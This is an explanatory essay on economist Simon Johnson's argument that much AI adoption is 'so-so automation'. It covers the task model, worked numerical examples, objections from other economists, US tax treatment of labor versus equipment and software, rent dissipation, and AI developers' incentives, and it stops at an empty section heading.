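# Simon Johnson on "so-so automation" and excessive automation in AI

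## Johnson's claim and the economic model behind it

So-so automation is the replacement of workers by machines or software that do the same work only a little more cheaply. Workers lose tasks, and the saving is too small to create much demand for labor elsewhere. Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that much of what companies now do with artificial intelligence fits this description. In the EconoFact podcast interview *The Social Bias of Technological Change* (2023), he said that "quite a lot of the AI innovations" then causing great excitement seemed to him and his co-author "to have this so-so characteristic." His usual example is the supermarket self-checkout, which predates generative AI. The store employs fewer cashiers, customers do the scanning without pay, and the store sells about the same quantity of groceries as before.

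Three years later, Johnson still expected AI to replace many people in relatively routine jobs, including office workers at the start of their careers. He called this the likely "default" in an interview with the *South China Morning Post* (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*), but added that it was too early to know for sure. His forecast covers only half of the so-so claim, since AI could replace many people and also be very productive.

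Johnson was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2007 and 2008 and teaches at MIT's Sloan School of Management. He and the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained and who lost from new technology over the past thousand years. The two shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity, not for work on automation. According to MIT Sloan's *AI Expert Spotlight*, Johnson also directs MIT's Shaping the Future of Work initiative with Acemoglu and the labor economist David Autor. In June 2026 he became chair of the UK's new AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth but does not set policy. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as a joint organization of the Treasury and the technology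 department.

### Who wrote what

Most of the economic theory here comes from Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, who built the formal model. They wrote of "so-so technologies," a phrase that an MIT Sloan article about the book credits to Acemoglu. In Acemoglu's work with Johnson, it became "so-so automation." Johnson told EconoFact that his reading of automation and inequality "comes heavily from Daron's work, particularly with Pascual Restrepo."

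Johnson adds history, an emphasis on power, and the application to AI. He and Acemoglu argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that new technology raises productivity, which then raises wages more or less automatically. Their main counterexample is the English cotton industry. Mechanized spinning made yarn cheap, which helped the handloom weavers who bought it. Then the power loom mechanized weaving, and the weavers' wages collapsed. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers, but the MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts that he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

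*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) concludes from this episode that automation can raise wages, but only alongside new tasks or enough extra hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for a share of the gains. The cotton gin, which Johnson discussed with EconoFact, is an extreme case of workers lacking that power. The gin made cotton profitable to grow across the American Deep South, but the enslaved people who grew it gained nothing from the invention and were forcibly moved and treated worse because of it.

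The power loom and the cotton gin were both hugely productive, so neither story is really about so-so automation. The weavers lost because the loom took over the one task they earned their living from, and the enslaved workers had no power to claim a share of the gains. The history therefore supports the broader proposition that productivity gains can bypass workers. The task model is needed to explain why a small gain should be worse for them than a large one.

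### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model production as a set of tasks, such as taking an order, packing a box, or answering a billing query. Workers do some of these tasks, and capital, meaning machines and software, does the rest. A firm gives a task to a machine if a machine can do it and is cheaper than a worker. In this framework, automation shifts tasks from workers to capital.

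Two things then happen to the demand for labor. The firm no longer needs people for the automated task, which is the displacement effect. But production has also become cheaper, so output grows, and with it the demand for labor in all the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. The total is

change in labor demand = productivity effect + displacement effect

where the displacement effect is negative. Its size depends on how many tasks the machine takes over, and it makes no difference whether the machine does them brilliantly or barely better than a person. The productivity effect, by contrast, grows with the saving. Hence the odd-sounding result that workers have more to fear from a mediocre machine than from an excellent one that takes the same tasks.

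Johnson illustrates a strong productivity effect with horses as the workers. In *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*, an interview with Nesterak, he pointed out that the number of horses in British transport rose as the railways spread. Trains had taken over long-distance transport, but more people were traveling, and they needed horse-drawn cabs at the station until the motorcar took over that task too.

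A third force can offset displacement: new tasks, in which people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Johnson's favorite case is Henry Ford. By his figures, artisans built 20,000 or 30,000 cars a year in the United States in 1900, and by the 1920s the industry made two to three million with 400,000 employees, many of them doing work that had not existed before. (He speaks of a hundredfold gain in productivity. The numbers he gives show a hundredfold gain in output, which is not the same thing, but the contrast with a self-checkout kiosk hardly depends on it.)

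Higher output per worker is not enough to make employers hire more, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue in *Rebalancing AI*, an essay for the IMF's magazine adapted from their book. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add, not according to average output. If a firm makes the same amount with half the staff, average output per worker doubles, but an additional worker may be worth no more to the firm than before, or less.

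### An illustration in numbers

The simplest version of the model specifies how good a machine has to be before workers as a group gain from it. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real economy.

Suppose that total capital and labor are fixed and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so each task keeps the same share of total spending when its price changes. Labor's share of income, G, then equals its share of the tasks, and the wage bill is G times output. Now suppose machines take over a small share d of all tasks, in which a worker costs c times as much as a machine.

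Labor's share drops from G to G − d, a proportional fall of d/G. Output rises by about d × ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Put together, the wage bill changes by about

d × (ln c − 1/G)

With G = 0.60 and d = 0.01, so that people do 60% of tasks and lose one task in every hundred, the results look like this:

| Cost of the machine | Output | Effect of labor's smaller share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
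| 10% below the worker's | +0.1% | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| Half the worker's | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| About 5.3 times cheaper | +1.7% | −1.7% | 0 |
| One tenth of the worker's | +2.3% | −1.7% | +0.6% |

The number of workers is fixed, so a lower wage bill means a lower average wage. Most managers would welcome a machine that did a job for half the money, but in this example it lowers workers' pay by 1%. For wages to break even, the machine has to be more than five times cheaper than labor. Even in the last row, where wages rise, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 59%. This matches a general result in Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper that automation always lowers the labor share of value added and *may* lower the demand for labor. New tasks that brought labor's share back to 60% would cancel the 1.7% loss in every row.

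In the model, whether a technology is so-so depends only on how much it cuts costs. Johnson sometimes uses the term more loosely. In the 2023 interview he complained that ChatGPT wrote mediocre drafts because such systems average out earlier human responses, and he called this "kind of the definition" of so-so automation. Under the model's definition, a superb draft is so-so if it costs almost as much as a human writer's, while a mediocre draft at a hundredth of the price may be a large saving if it is all the customer needs. Quality matters because a bad answer creates costs later, as when a customer fails to get help from an automated line and then needs a person anyway.

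The complaint was also about the AI of mid-2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Acemoglu and Johnson allowed for this in December 2023, when they wrote in *Rebalancing AI* that generative AI could master tasks requiring flexibility and judgment, and could bring "sizable productivity gains as costs fall and reliability improves." A technology can start in the top row of the table and move down, so any judgment that a use of AI is so-so needs to be revisited as prices and abilities change.

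### What happens if capital can grow

The illustration's weakest assumption is that the stock of capital is fixed. When machines take over more tasks, demand for capital rises and its owners earn more. In the top row of the table, the return on capital rises by about 2.6%. Normally that would attract investment, which would eventually bring the return back down and push wages up.

Caselli and Manning base an objection on this in *Robot arithmetic* (2019). They show that new technology raises the average wage if the prices of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, fall relative to the prices of consumer goods, which most data suggest they do. The reasoning is easiest to see in the special case with one good and one type of worker, which they work through in their 2017 discussion paper. Everything the economy produces, after paying for materials, goes either to capital or to labor.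 If investors will supply any amount of capital at a constant return, capital never earns more than that return, however good the technology, so the extra output goes to labor.

In the example above, this changes the sign of the result. If the return on capital stays constant and machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, the average wage rises by about d × ln c / G. The machine that is 10% cheaper raises the average wage by roughly 0.2%, compared with a 1.6% fall when capital is fixed. The machine at a tenth of the cost raises it by 3.8%. So on these assumptions, even so-so automation eventually raises the average wage slightly.

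Caselli and Manning state clearly that their theorem depends on constant returns to scale and competitive markets. If new technology lets firms raise their markups over cost, or drives up the interest rate, wages can fall. If a scarce input other than labor becomes essential, such as a rare earth needed for robots (their example), its owners may collect the gains. The theorem also concerns averages. At least one type of worker must gain, but a majority may lose unless people can move freely between occupations or the winners compensate the losers. Moving is hard for some workers, such as a 50-year-old call center agent who would have to retrain as an electrician.

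Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting and do not model the transition between them. In the so-so example, the capital stock would have to grow by about 4% before wages ended up higher, and that growth requires saving. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, do model the transition, assuming that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their benchmark case, real wages fall at first and rise later, but Berg and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that the rise can easily take generations.

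In a later reply, Acemoglu (2024) accepts that more capital always raises wages in competitive markets with constant returns, but only if the extra capital doesn't change firms' techniques. If it leads them to adopt techniques that need fewer people, wages may not rise. This seems to answer the objection only in part, because Caselli and Manning's result also holds for labor-saving techniques, provided the return on capital does not change.

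So-so automation therefore does not necessarily make workers as a whole poorer in the long run, but a narrower version of the claim holds. In the illustration, automation still lowers labor's share, and small savings help workers much less than large ones (+0.2% against +3.8%). Some groups can also lose permanently, and higher wages may take longer than a working life to arrive.

### The American record from 1947 to 2017

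Theory doesn't settle whether displacement or reinstatement is larger, so Acemoglu and Restrepo set out to measure both for the United States. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labor by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so new tasks made up for nearly all the demand lost to automation. Between 1987 and 2017, changes in the mix of tasks reduced labor demand by an estimated 0.35% a year, or about 10% in total. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment after 1987 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

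Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these numbers from each industry's labor share, the part of its value added that goes to workers, rather than from counts of tasks lost and gained. They take the change in that share, subtract what shifts in the relative cost of labor and capital would explain, and read the rest as a change in the mix of tasks. They count a fall in this remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If an industry automated heavily and also created many new tasks within the same five years, the estimates capture only the difference between the two.

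Anything else that changes an industry's labor share can also end up in the remainder. Growing market power could do this. If a few dominant firms raise their profits, labor's share falls and the method counts the fall as displacement, even if no firm has automated anything. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked the remainder against other data and found that it fell more in industries with more robots and more routine jobs. That makes automation a plausible part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't measure how large a part.

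The combination of fast displacement and slow productivity growth after 1987 matters most for Johnson's argument. An economy full of so-so automation would look like this, but so would one where automation was going well and productivity growth had slowed for unrelated reasons. The series also stops in 2017, before generative AI was in use.

### Why "so-so" does not mean "excessive"

Johnson and his co-authors also hold that there is too much automation, meaning more than is best for society. This is a different claim from saying that much of it is so-so, meaning that it saves little. The machine in the top row of the table is so-so, but total output still rises by 0.1%, and the owners of capital gain slightly more than the workers lose. Many people would object to how those gains and losses are distributed, but that objection would not show that the economy would produce more without the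 machine.

To show that automation is excessive, one has to show that its costs and benefits to the firm differ from those to society. Suppose a machine uses 5% more real resources than the worker it replaces but costs the firm 5% less because prices are distorted. The firm installs the machine, the worker loses the task, and total output falls. A tax system that taxes wages more heavily than equipment could distort prices in this way. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) list further market failures, including misaligned incentives among firms and AI developers.

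A small distortion can change the decision to automate only when the true saving is close to zero. A machine at a tenth of the worker's cost would be adopted under almost any tax code. If there is excessive automation, then, a good deal of it is probably so-so. But so-so automation need not be excessive. Self-checkout, for example, saves a store little and seems to push a cost onto customers, who aren't paid for scanning. Yet shoppers who hate the kiosks can go to another store, and if the first one has to cut its prices to keep them, it is in effect paying for their time.

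## How the tax code can favor machines over workers

Taxes are one reason a machine can cost a firm less than it costs society. In their 2026 essay on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that the US taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for buying algorithms to do the same work. They want the marginal tax (the tax on one more dollar of spending) to be the same for hiring and training workers as for buying equipment or software. Johnson was milder in a Bloomberg interview with Curran (2026), where he called the tax code "a bit too favorable to machines relative to people."

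The essay's one paragraph on the subject takes its evidence from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). Johnson did not co-write that study, but his tax argument depends on it.

### How a tax gap leads to too much automation

Suppose a worker costs a firm 100, of which 25 goes to the government in payroll and income tax. The worker takes home 75 and would not do the job for less. A machine could do the same work using 90 in resources, plus 5 in tax, so the firm saves 5 by automating. The government loses 20 in revenue, and the worker loses 75 in pay but gains free time they value at 75. Society is 15 worse off because it uses 90 in resources to do work that someone would have done for 75.

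The example assumes the worker stays out of work. If the worker moved straight into another job worth 100 to an employer, the machine would free up 100 worth of labor for 90, and society would gain 10. So the tax gap does harm only to the extent that it lowers employment.

Acemoglu and colleagues add a second reason why employment may be too low. Many workers earn more than the minimum they would accept, and they put this margin at 15%, based on how much earnings permanently fall after a job loss. The worker in the example would then do the job for about 64, so the loss to society grows from 15 to 26.

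Firms automate first where the machine's advantage is greatest, and they stop where a machine costs them as much as a worker. Automating the last tasks therefore saves them almost nothing, which makes it so-so automation, but it displaces workers just as the earlier automation did. Leaving these tasks to people lowers output only slightly and saves jobs.

This reasoning fails if automation is limited by what machines can do, as the study acknowledges in a footnote. Automating a task may save a lot of money immediately if machines have only just become able to do it. That exception could matter for AI, since a new model can do a task that no machine could do a year earlier, at a small fraction of a worker's cost.

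### The size of the gap

The study estimates that the effective tax rate on labor is 25.5% of what a worker costs the employer. This rate combines the 15.3% payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10%, and adjusts for workers valuing a dollar of employer benefits at only about 65 cents. Counting the public benefits that people give up when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5%.

The effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s, and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let a firm deduct the price of a machine from its taxable profit. A firm normally spreads this deduction over several years, but bonus depreciation lets it take some or all of it in the first year.

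With 100% bonus depreciation and a 21% corporate tax, a firm that buys a $100 machine immediately saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs it $79. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. The firm therefore gets 79% of the income for 79% of the price, which is the same rate of return as with no corporate tax. If the firm borrows to buy the machine, it can usually deduct the interest too, and the tax can turn into a small subsidy.

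However, the labor rate applies to the whole cost of a worker, while the capital rate applies only to an investment's return after depreciation. By the study's figures, a $100 piece of equipment loses about $15 of its value each year, and investors want about $4 after tax. To pay them $4, the firm has to earn $5.00 at a tax rate of 20% and $4.21 at a rate of 5%. The lower rate therefore reduces the machine's yearly cost from about $19.80 to $19.00, or by 4%, which is enough to change mainly those decisions that were already close.

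The study's model probably exaggerates this effect because it assumes that all capital depreciates by 5.5% a year. In the study's own data, equipment depreciates by 14% a year and software by 23%. When an asset wears out faster, the taxed return is a smaller share of its cost.

In a comment published with the study, the economist Eric Zwick argued that the study also gives bonus depreciation too much weight. The bonus changes when a firm takes its deductions but not their total, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. Tax payments fall in the year of the investment and rise later. Zwick worried that the study's estimates, which draw on taxes paid each year, miss part of the later rise. He still thought it fairly uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen over time, but was not sure it was much lower than in the early 1980s, when firms also received an investment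 tax credit.

### What the best rates would be

To judge whether the gap is a mistake, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the rates that would raise the same revenue at the least cost to households. The general rule is to tax more lightly whatever responds more strongly to tax. In the study's baseline, the best rates t satisfy

capital: t / (1 − t) = m / e_K

labor: t / (1 − t) = m / e_L − 0.15 × (1 − m)

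Here m reflects how much revenue the government needs, and 0.15 is the margin by which workers' pay exceeds what they would accept. The elasticities e_K and e_L measure how strongly the supplies of capital and labor respond. The study sets e_K at 0.65, so if investors keep 10% more of their return, the capital stock eventually grows by about 6.5%. It sets e_L at 0.7. An m of about 0.236 then gives the published best rates of 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labor.

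| | Labor tax | Capital tax | Employment | Labor share | Net output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax system of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | – | 56.0% | – | – |
| Estimated best rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | +4.02% | 56.8% | +0.44% | +0.38% |
| 2010s rates plus a 10.15% automation tax | 25.5% | 10% | +1.14% | 57.9% | −0.10% | +0.09% |

Employment would rise by 4.02%, but the welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38% increase in household consumption. The welfare gain is so much smaller because people who work more give up time they value.

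Johnson's proposal to tax labor and capital equally is more modest than this optimum, which taxes labor less than capital. In the study's model, equal rates would be best if, for example, the two elasticities were the same and workers earned only the minimum they would accept.

This result depends on how strongly capital responds. Zwick pointed to estimates of 6 to 14 for the elasticity (e_K) that the study sets at 0.65. If the other baseline figures stay the same, the formulas imply that a 10% tax on capital is too low only if e_K is below about 2.8, and a 5% tax only if it is below about 5.9. Throughout Zwick's range, then, the bias against labor disappears or reverses.

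Zwick's range comes from how investment responded to a temporary tax break, not from how much people save in the long run. The study uses wealth tax reforms in Europe, which suggest long-run elasticities of about 0.6 to 1.9. Acemoglu replied at the conference that firms may find capital easy to get even when the total supply from savers responds slowly, though he agreed that the evidence was noisy. The economist Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the study, was concerned that the elasticity for the United States could be above one because money moves easily between countries.

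The long-run effect of automation on wages also depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to its return. Caselli and Manning's argument that workers gain on average assumes a constant return on capital, which means an infinite elasticity. If that assumption is right, there is also little case for taxing capital more. If capital responds as weakly as Acemoglu and colleagues believe, the tax bias is real and wages take longer to recover.

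The exact percentages are not very reliable. The March 2020 draft, which Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarizes, put the best tax rate on labor at 9% and the employment gain at 6.5%. By publication, the tax rate had doubled and the employment gain had shrunk by more than a third.

### A tax on so-so automation

If Congress can't or won't change the main rates, the study proposes an automation tax of 10.15%. A firm would then automate a task only if that cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. The machine in the example above saves 5%, so the firm would keep the worker, but it would still install a machine that cost half as much as the worker.

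The automation tax applies only to capital used in tasks where people still have a strong advantage over machines, unlike a general robot tax. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the model change the capital tax as well, the automation tax rises to 12.9% and the capital tax falls slightly, to 8.39%. Better machines in tasks that are already automated displace nobody, and they raise the demand for people in the remaining tasks.

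Katz doubted that a tax authority could apply such a rule. The tax code can treat software differently from buildings, but one piece of software may replace workers while another helps them. Firms would also relabel their purchases. Zwick noted that bonus depreciation, a much simpler rule, has already created an industry of consultants who reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment.

Katz also questioned whether so-so automation is easy to recognize in advance. Self-driving trucks might at first save little and displace many drivers, then cut transport costs so much that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. A small saving can also decide whether a factory survives foreign competition. Katz cited a French study by Aghion and others, which found that automation raised employment in industries that compete internationally but not in others.

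Acemoglu conceded that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought. He preferred to reduce payroll taxes and the favorable tax treatment of capital, which in the model makes an automation tax unnecessary.

### What investment tax breaks did to jobs

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, compared US counties by how much their industries gained from bonus depreciation. Employment rose by 2% in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 25th, and investment rose by 3.3%. Wages didn't change.

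The tax study's model predicts that cheaper capital raises employment a little, so job gains alone do not contradict it. The disagreement is over how much each extra job costs the government. In the model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost $162,851 per job, while a cut in labor taxes would have cost $45,954. Garrett and colleagues estimate $53,000 per job for bonus depreciation, about a third of the model's figure for capital tax cuts. Their figure may be too low for the country as a whole, because comparing counties can count jobs that moved between them as new.

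Employment rose once and then stayed at its new level over the longer run, while capital kept growing. Garrett and colleagues infer that firms substitute capital for labor more easily over time, possibly enough that cheaper capital lowers labor's share of income.

In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used confidential census data to study individual manufacturing plants. Tax breaks again raised both investment and employment, and a 2022 version of the paper found that demand increased most for production workers, who work directly with the machines. According to the Census Bureau's version, lower costs led plants to expand and use more of everything. Neither wages nor productivity rose.

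These results are evidence against the idea that a tax break for equipment mainly destroys jobs. They may not apply to AI, though, because a new factory machine often needs an operator, while software that answers customers' questions may need very few people.

### The 2025 tax act and newer estimates

The 100% bonus from the 2017 reform was temporary and had begun to shrink when Congress made it permanent in 2025. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives the tax rates "today" as 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment. The center, which Johnson co-directs, takes both figures from the 2020 study. The 5% is therefore not a new estimate, but it may still be roughly right because the 2018 rules it described also allowed full immediate deduction.

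The 2025 act also lets firms immediately deduct research and development costs, including the cost of developing software in the United States. This helps companies that build AI, but much of this spending goes to engineers' pay, so the rule also lowers the cost of employing people. A business that subscribes to an AI service deducts the fee as a running cost, as it does wages, so it benefits from bonus depreciation only if the provider passes on its own tax savings on servers.

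In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026), a tax analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, denies that the tax code favors machines over workers at all. He argues that letting firms deduct the cost of machines immediately treats machines the same as wages, which firms have always deducted in the year they pay them. He cites a Treasury estimate of 17% for the average federal tax rate on labor, and estimates mostly between the mid-20s and the mid-30s for investment.

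Michel is right that the corporate tax favors neither workers nor machines once a firm can deduct spending on both immediately. His figures for investment are less relevant to automation because they are averages. An average rate includes the tax on unusually high profits, but a firm deciding whether to automate one more so-so task doesn't expect such profits.

The payroll tax remains, but Michel argues that workers bear it through lower pay, so it doesn't make them more expensive to hire. That would be fully true only if people worked the same amount regardless of their take-home pay. Michel accepts that the tax changes workers' behavior, and in the 2020 study it lowers employment through that change.

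### Johnson's own tax proposals

Johnson told Curran that the payroll tax is the main tax on lower-income workers and should be lower. According to MIT News, he has also argued in *Wired* for lower payroll taxes on entry-level jobs, where he expects AI to replace many people. "The right lever to pull is one that reduces costs to employers," he said.

Of Johnson's arguments, the one about taxes depends least on the disputed estimates, because cutting taxes on labor doesn't require anyone to identify so-so automation. But the cut would have to be funded, and taxes on labor bring in two-thirds of federal revenue, according to Wenger (2026) in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* In the 2020 study, raising the tax on capital from 10% to 26.65% pays for the cut. A cut limited to entry-level jobs would cost much less.

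In May 2026 Johnson also spoke favorably of a compute tax, a tax on the computing power that AI uses. Michel quotes him as calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation." In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that it would slow automation but not that it would be sensible. He and Michel both object that computing power is an input to other products, so the tax would pile up as firms sell to one another. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresianu (2026) object more generally to taxes aimed at one technology. Both work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low rates on broad tax bases.

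The 2020 study gives only limited support to Johnson's position here. A compute tax would mostly deter uses of AI that save little, since highly productive uses would still be worthwhile at a higher price. But it would apply equally to software that replaces a call center agent and to a tool that helps an electrician find a fault, and Johnson wants more tools like the electrician's.

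## Why employers and AI developers may favor automation

Even if the tax code treated workers and machines equally, firms could have reasons to automate too much. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give several in their 2026 essay on pro-worker AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think companies are building and buying too little of it.

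They acknowledge that their evidence for that is thin. There are no authoritative estimates of where AI investment goes. They cite "anecdotal evidence" that a great deal of it is aimed at automation, and call their assessment that firms are not adopting pro-worker tools "informal." They also concede that there may be a simpler explanation than market failure, which is that pro-worker AI is harder to build or less profitable than they believe.

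### Costs that employers do not pay

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite research finding that job losses contribute to early deaths, family breakups and substance abuse, especially when many people in one community lose work. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine has little reason to consider these harms. In the United States, firms that lay off more people usually pay more unemployment insurance tax, but the extra tax covers only part of the cost of benefits and none of the harm to health or families.

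As with the tax gap, these costs matter most for so-so automation, where even modest harm to the worker can exceed the firm's saving. But the same reasoning applies to a firm that moves its factory abroad, and some of the cited research is about the decline of manufacturing, coal and steel, not automation. The reasoning supports making layoffs more expensive, or helping people who lose their jobs, at least as much as it supports discouraging AI. The essay also does not estimate the social cost per lost job, so one cannot tell how much automation the argument would rule out.

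### Why firms target well-paid jobs

Economists use the term "rent" for the extra pay that workers lose when they have to take their next best job. The tax study put it at 15%. A rent may exist because a union negotiated high pay or because the employer pays extra to keep staff motivated. Suppose a job pays 135, and the worker could produce and earn 100 elsewhere. A machine that does the job for 120 saves the firm 15. But society spends 120 to free up labor worth 100 elsewhere, so it loses 20. Unlike the loss from the tax gap, this loss occurs even if the worker finds the other job immediately.

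In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) try to measure how much this has mattered. Johnson did not co-write the study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, but his essay with Acemoglu and Autor relies on it. The study covers the United States from 1980 to 2016, so it provides no direct evidence about generative AI.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants, then estimated what share of each group's tasks machines had taken over. They used the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery to predict the fall in labor's share in 49 industries, and assigned the losses to the groups that had done the most routine work in those industries.

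Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation had worse wage growth, especially among their better-paid members. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell relative to other groups by about 16% in the lower part of a group's pay range and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the larger fall among better-paid workers as lost rents, because someone who earns much more than similar workers is more likely to hold a job that pays a premium.

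They also checked whether the affected groups had moved out of high-rent jobs, which they identified from pay differences across industries and occupations, how much people's pay fell after a layoff, and how rarely people quit. The automated jobs paid a premium of 19% to 45%, with a central estimate of 35%. Allowing for unpleasant working conditions, which also raise pay, made little difference.

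In the model, firms hire until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage, so workers who move to lower-paid jobs also produce less. By the main estimate, automation cut costs enough to raise productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but the loss of high-rent jobs canceled 90% of that gain. If the wage premium in those jobs was 20% instead of 35%, their loss canceled 60%. Automation therefore raised productivity by only 0.3% to 1.3% over the period, while overall US productivity grew by 30%.

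These figures depend heavily on an assumption that machines cut the cost of each automated task by 30%. That number comes from research on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry because they lack detailed data on other technologies. A simplified version of their calculation shows how much it matters:

| Pay premium in automated jobs | Cost saving from the machine | Share of the saving that society loses |
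|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 56% |
| 35% | 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 30% | 111% |
| 35% | 20% | 130% |
| 35% | 50% | 52% |

If the losses exceed 100% of the gain, automation lowers productivity. If machines typically halved costs, about half of the gain would remain, a much better result than the study's estimate that 60% to 90% is lost. AI may save much more or much less than robots do, so that estimate can't simply be applied to AI.

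The study also assumes that rents are fixed. In the example above, the worker would rather take a pay cut to 115 than move to a job paying 100, and the firm would rather pay 115 than buy the machine for 120. If they could agree on that wage, the inefficient automation would not happen. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that their two methods give similar results, as one would expect if workers lost their premiums by losing good jobs rather than by accepting lower pay in the same jobs.

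They attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, including about 10 percentage points from lost rents. In *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, an MIT News article by Dizikes (2026), Acemoglu says that many managers might happily reduce productivity by 1% if profits rose. In the model, managers can do this without intending any harm, by automating jobs they notice are expensive.

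Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest that some managers who have hostile relations with a union automate deliberately, to make the company less dependent on union members and strengthen its position in negotiations. As evidence, they cite a study finding that firms close unionized plants and shift the work to non-union ones. The study shows that some firms try to escape unions, but not that they use automation to do it.

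Managers may also buy AI because their competitors have. This could lead to wasteful purchases, but it would favor automation only if those competitors were buying AI to automate work. The essay acknowledges that managers may pursue aims other than profit, but it offers no evidence on whether they copy competitors.

### What AI companies sell

If employers want to cut labor costs, AI companies will sell them software that does so. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that the leading firms have built expertise in developing automation software and marketing it to large businesses. A tool that helps nurses take on harder cases might need years of investment, while the automation product is ready to sell.

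Start-ups could develop pro-worker tools instead, but many build on the large firms' platforms and hope to sell their technology, or the whole company, to one of those firms, so they have reason to develop whatever fits the large firms' existing business. In the extreme case, a large firm may see pro-worker tools as a threat to its main source of profit.

This is a plausible account of why the market might be slow to change, but the essay gives no figures on what start-ups build or whom they sell to. Some suppliers also have an incentive to avoid replacing workers, because much business software is priced per user and they sell fewer subscriptions when their customers employ fewer people. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect some correction in the long run if pro-worker tools are an unexploited opportunity.

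### The pursuit of AGI

Johnson's most distinctive argument is about ideas rather than prices. *Power and Progress* argues that technology follows the vision of whoever has the power to persuade others. Its cautionary example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal without locks and then insisted on the same design in Panama. Investors trusted him because of Suez, but the Panama project collapsed after some 20,000 people had died.

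Johnson and Acemoglu believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a similarly powerful vision for AI researchers. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Researchers with this goal will naturally measure progress by how well a machine does what people already do. Tools for work that nobody can yet do may get less attention and money. A company that expects AGI within a few years also has little reason to develop a tool for electricians, who might not be needed by the time it is finished.

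The book's alternative is "machine usefulness," building machines that extend human abilities. One of its heroes is the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 hoped for a close partnership between human brains and computers. The 2026 essay gives a modest modern example from a Chinese delivery platform, which added a chatbot that converts text to speech and back so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These couriers had received worse customer reviews than others, and the tool closed the gap.

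Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also make a practical argument for this approach. Software that replaces an expert has to be right almost every time, while software that advises one can be useful despite its mistakes. This argument was strong for unreliable systems, but it weakens as AI improves. In February 2026 they considered AGI distant and argued that, since nobody can be certain when it will arrive, it makes sense to prepare for futures without it.

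Their own examples complicate the claim about vision. The Schneider Electric electrician's assistant they praise runs on a large language model, a technology that companies pursuing AGI have done the most to advance. A model that can diagnose an electrical fault may help an electrician or replace one. Research aimed at AGI can therefore produce pro-worker tools as a by-product, and Schneider and the delivery platform both built theirs without the field first changing its goals.

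It may also be impossible to tell in advance which inventions will replace workers, a problem Katz raised about taxing so-so automation. The essay compares an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson guess that the two are technologically similar. Their purposes differ, since the first supports workers' independence and the second apparently enforces central control. The three can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the assistant the way Amazon uses its app. If they can't predict this for an existing product, a government agency would struggle to do so for a research proposal. It would have a better chance of regulating how employers use a tool once it exists.

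### Criticism of Acemoglu, and what it means for Johnson

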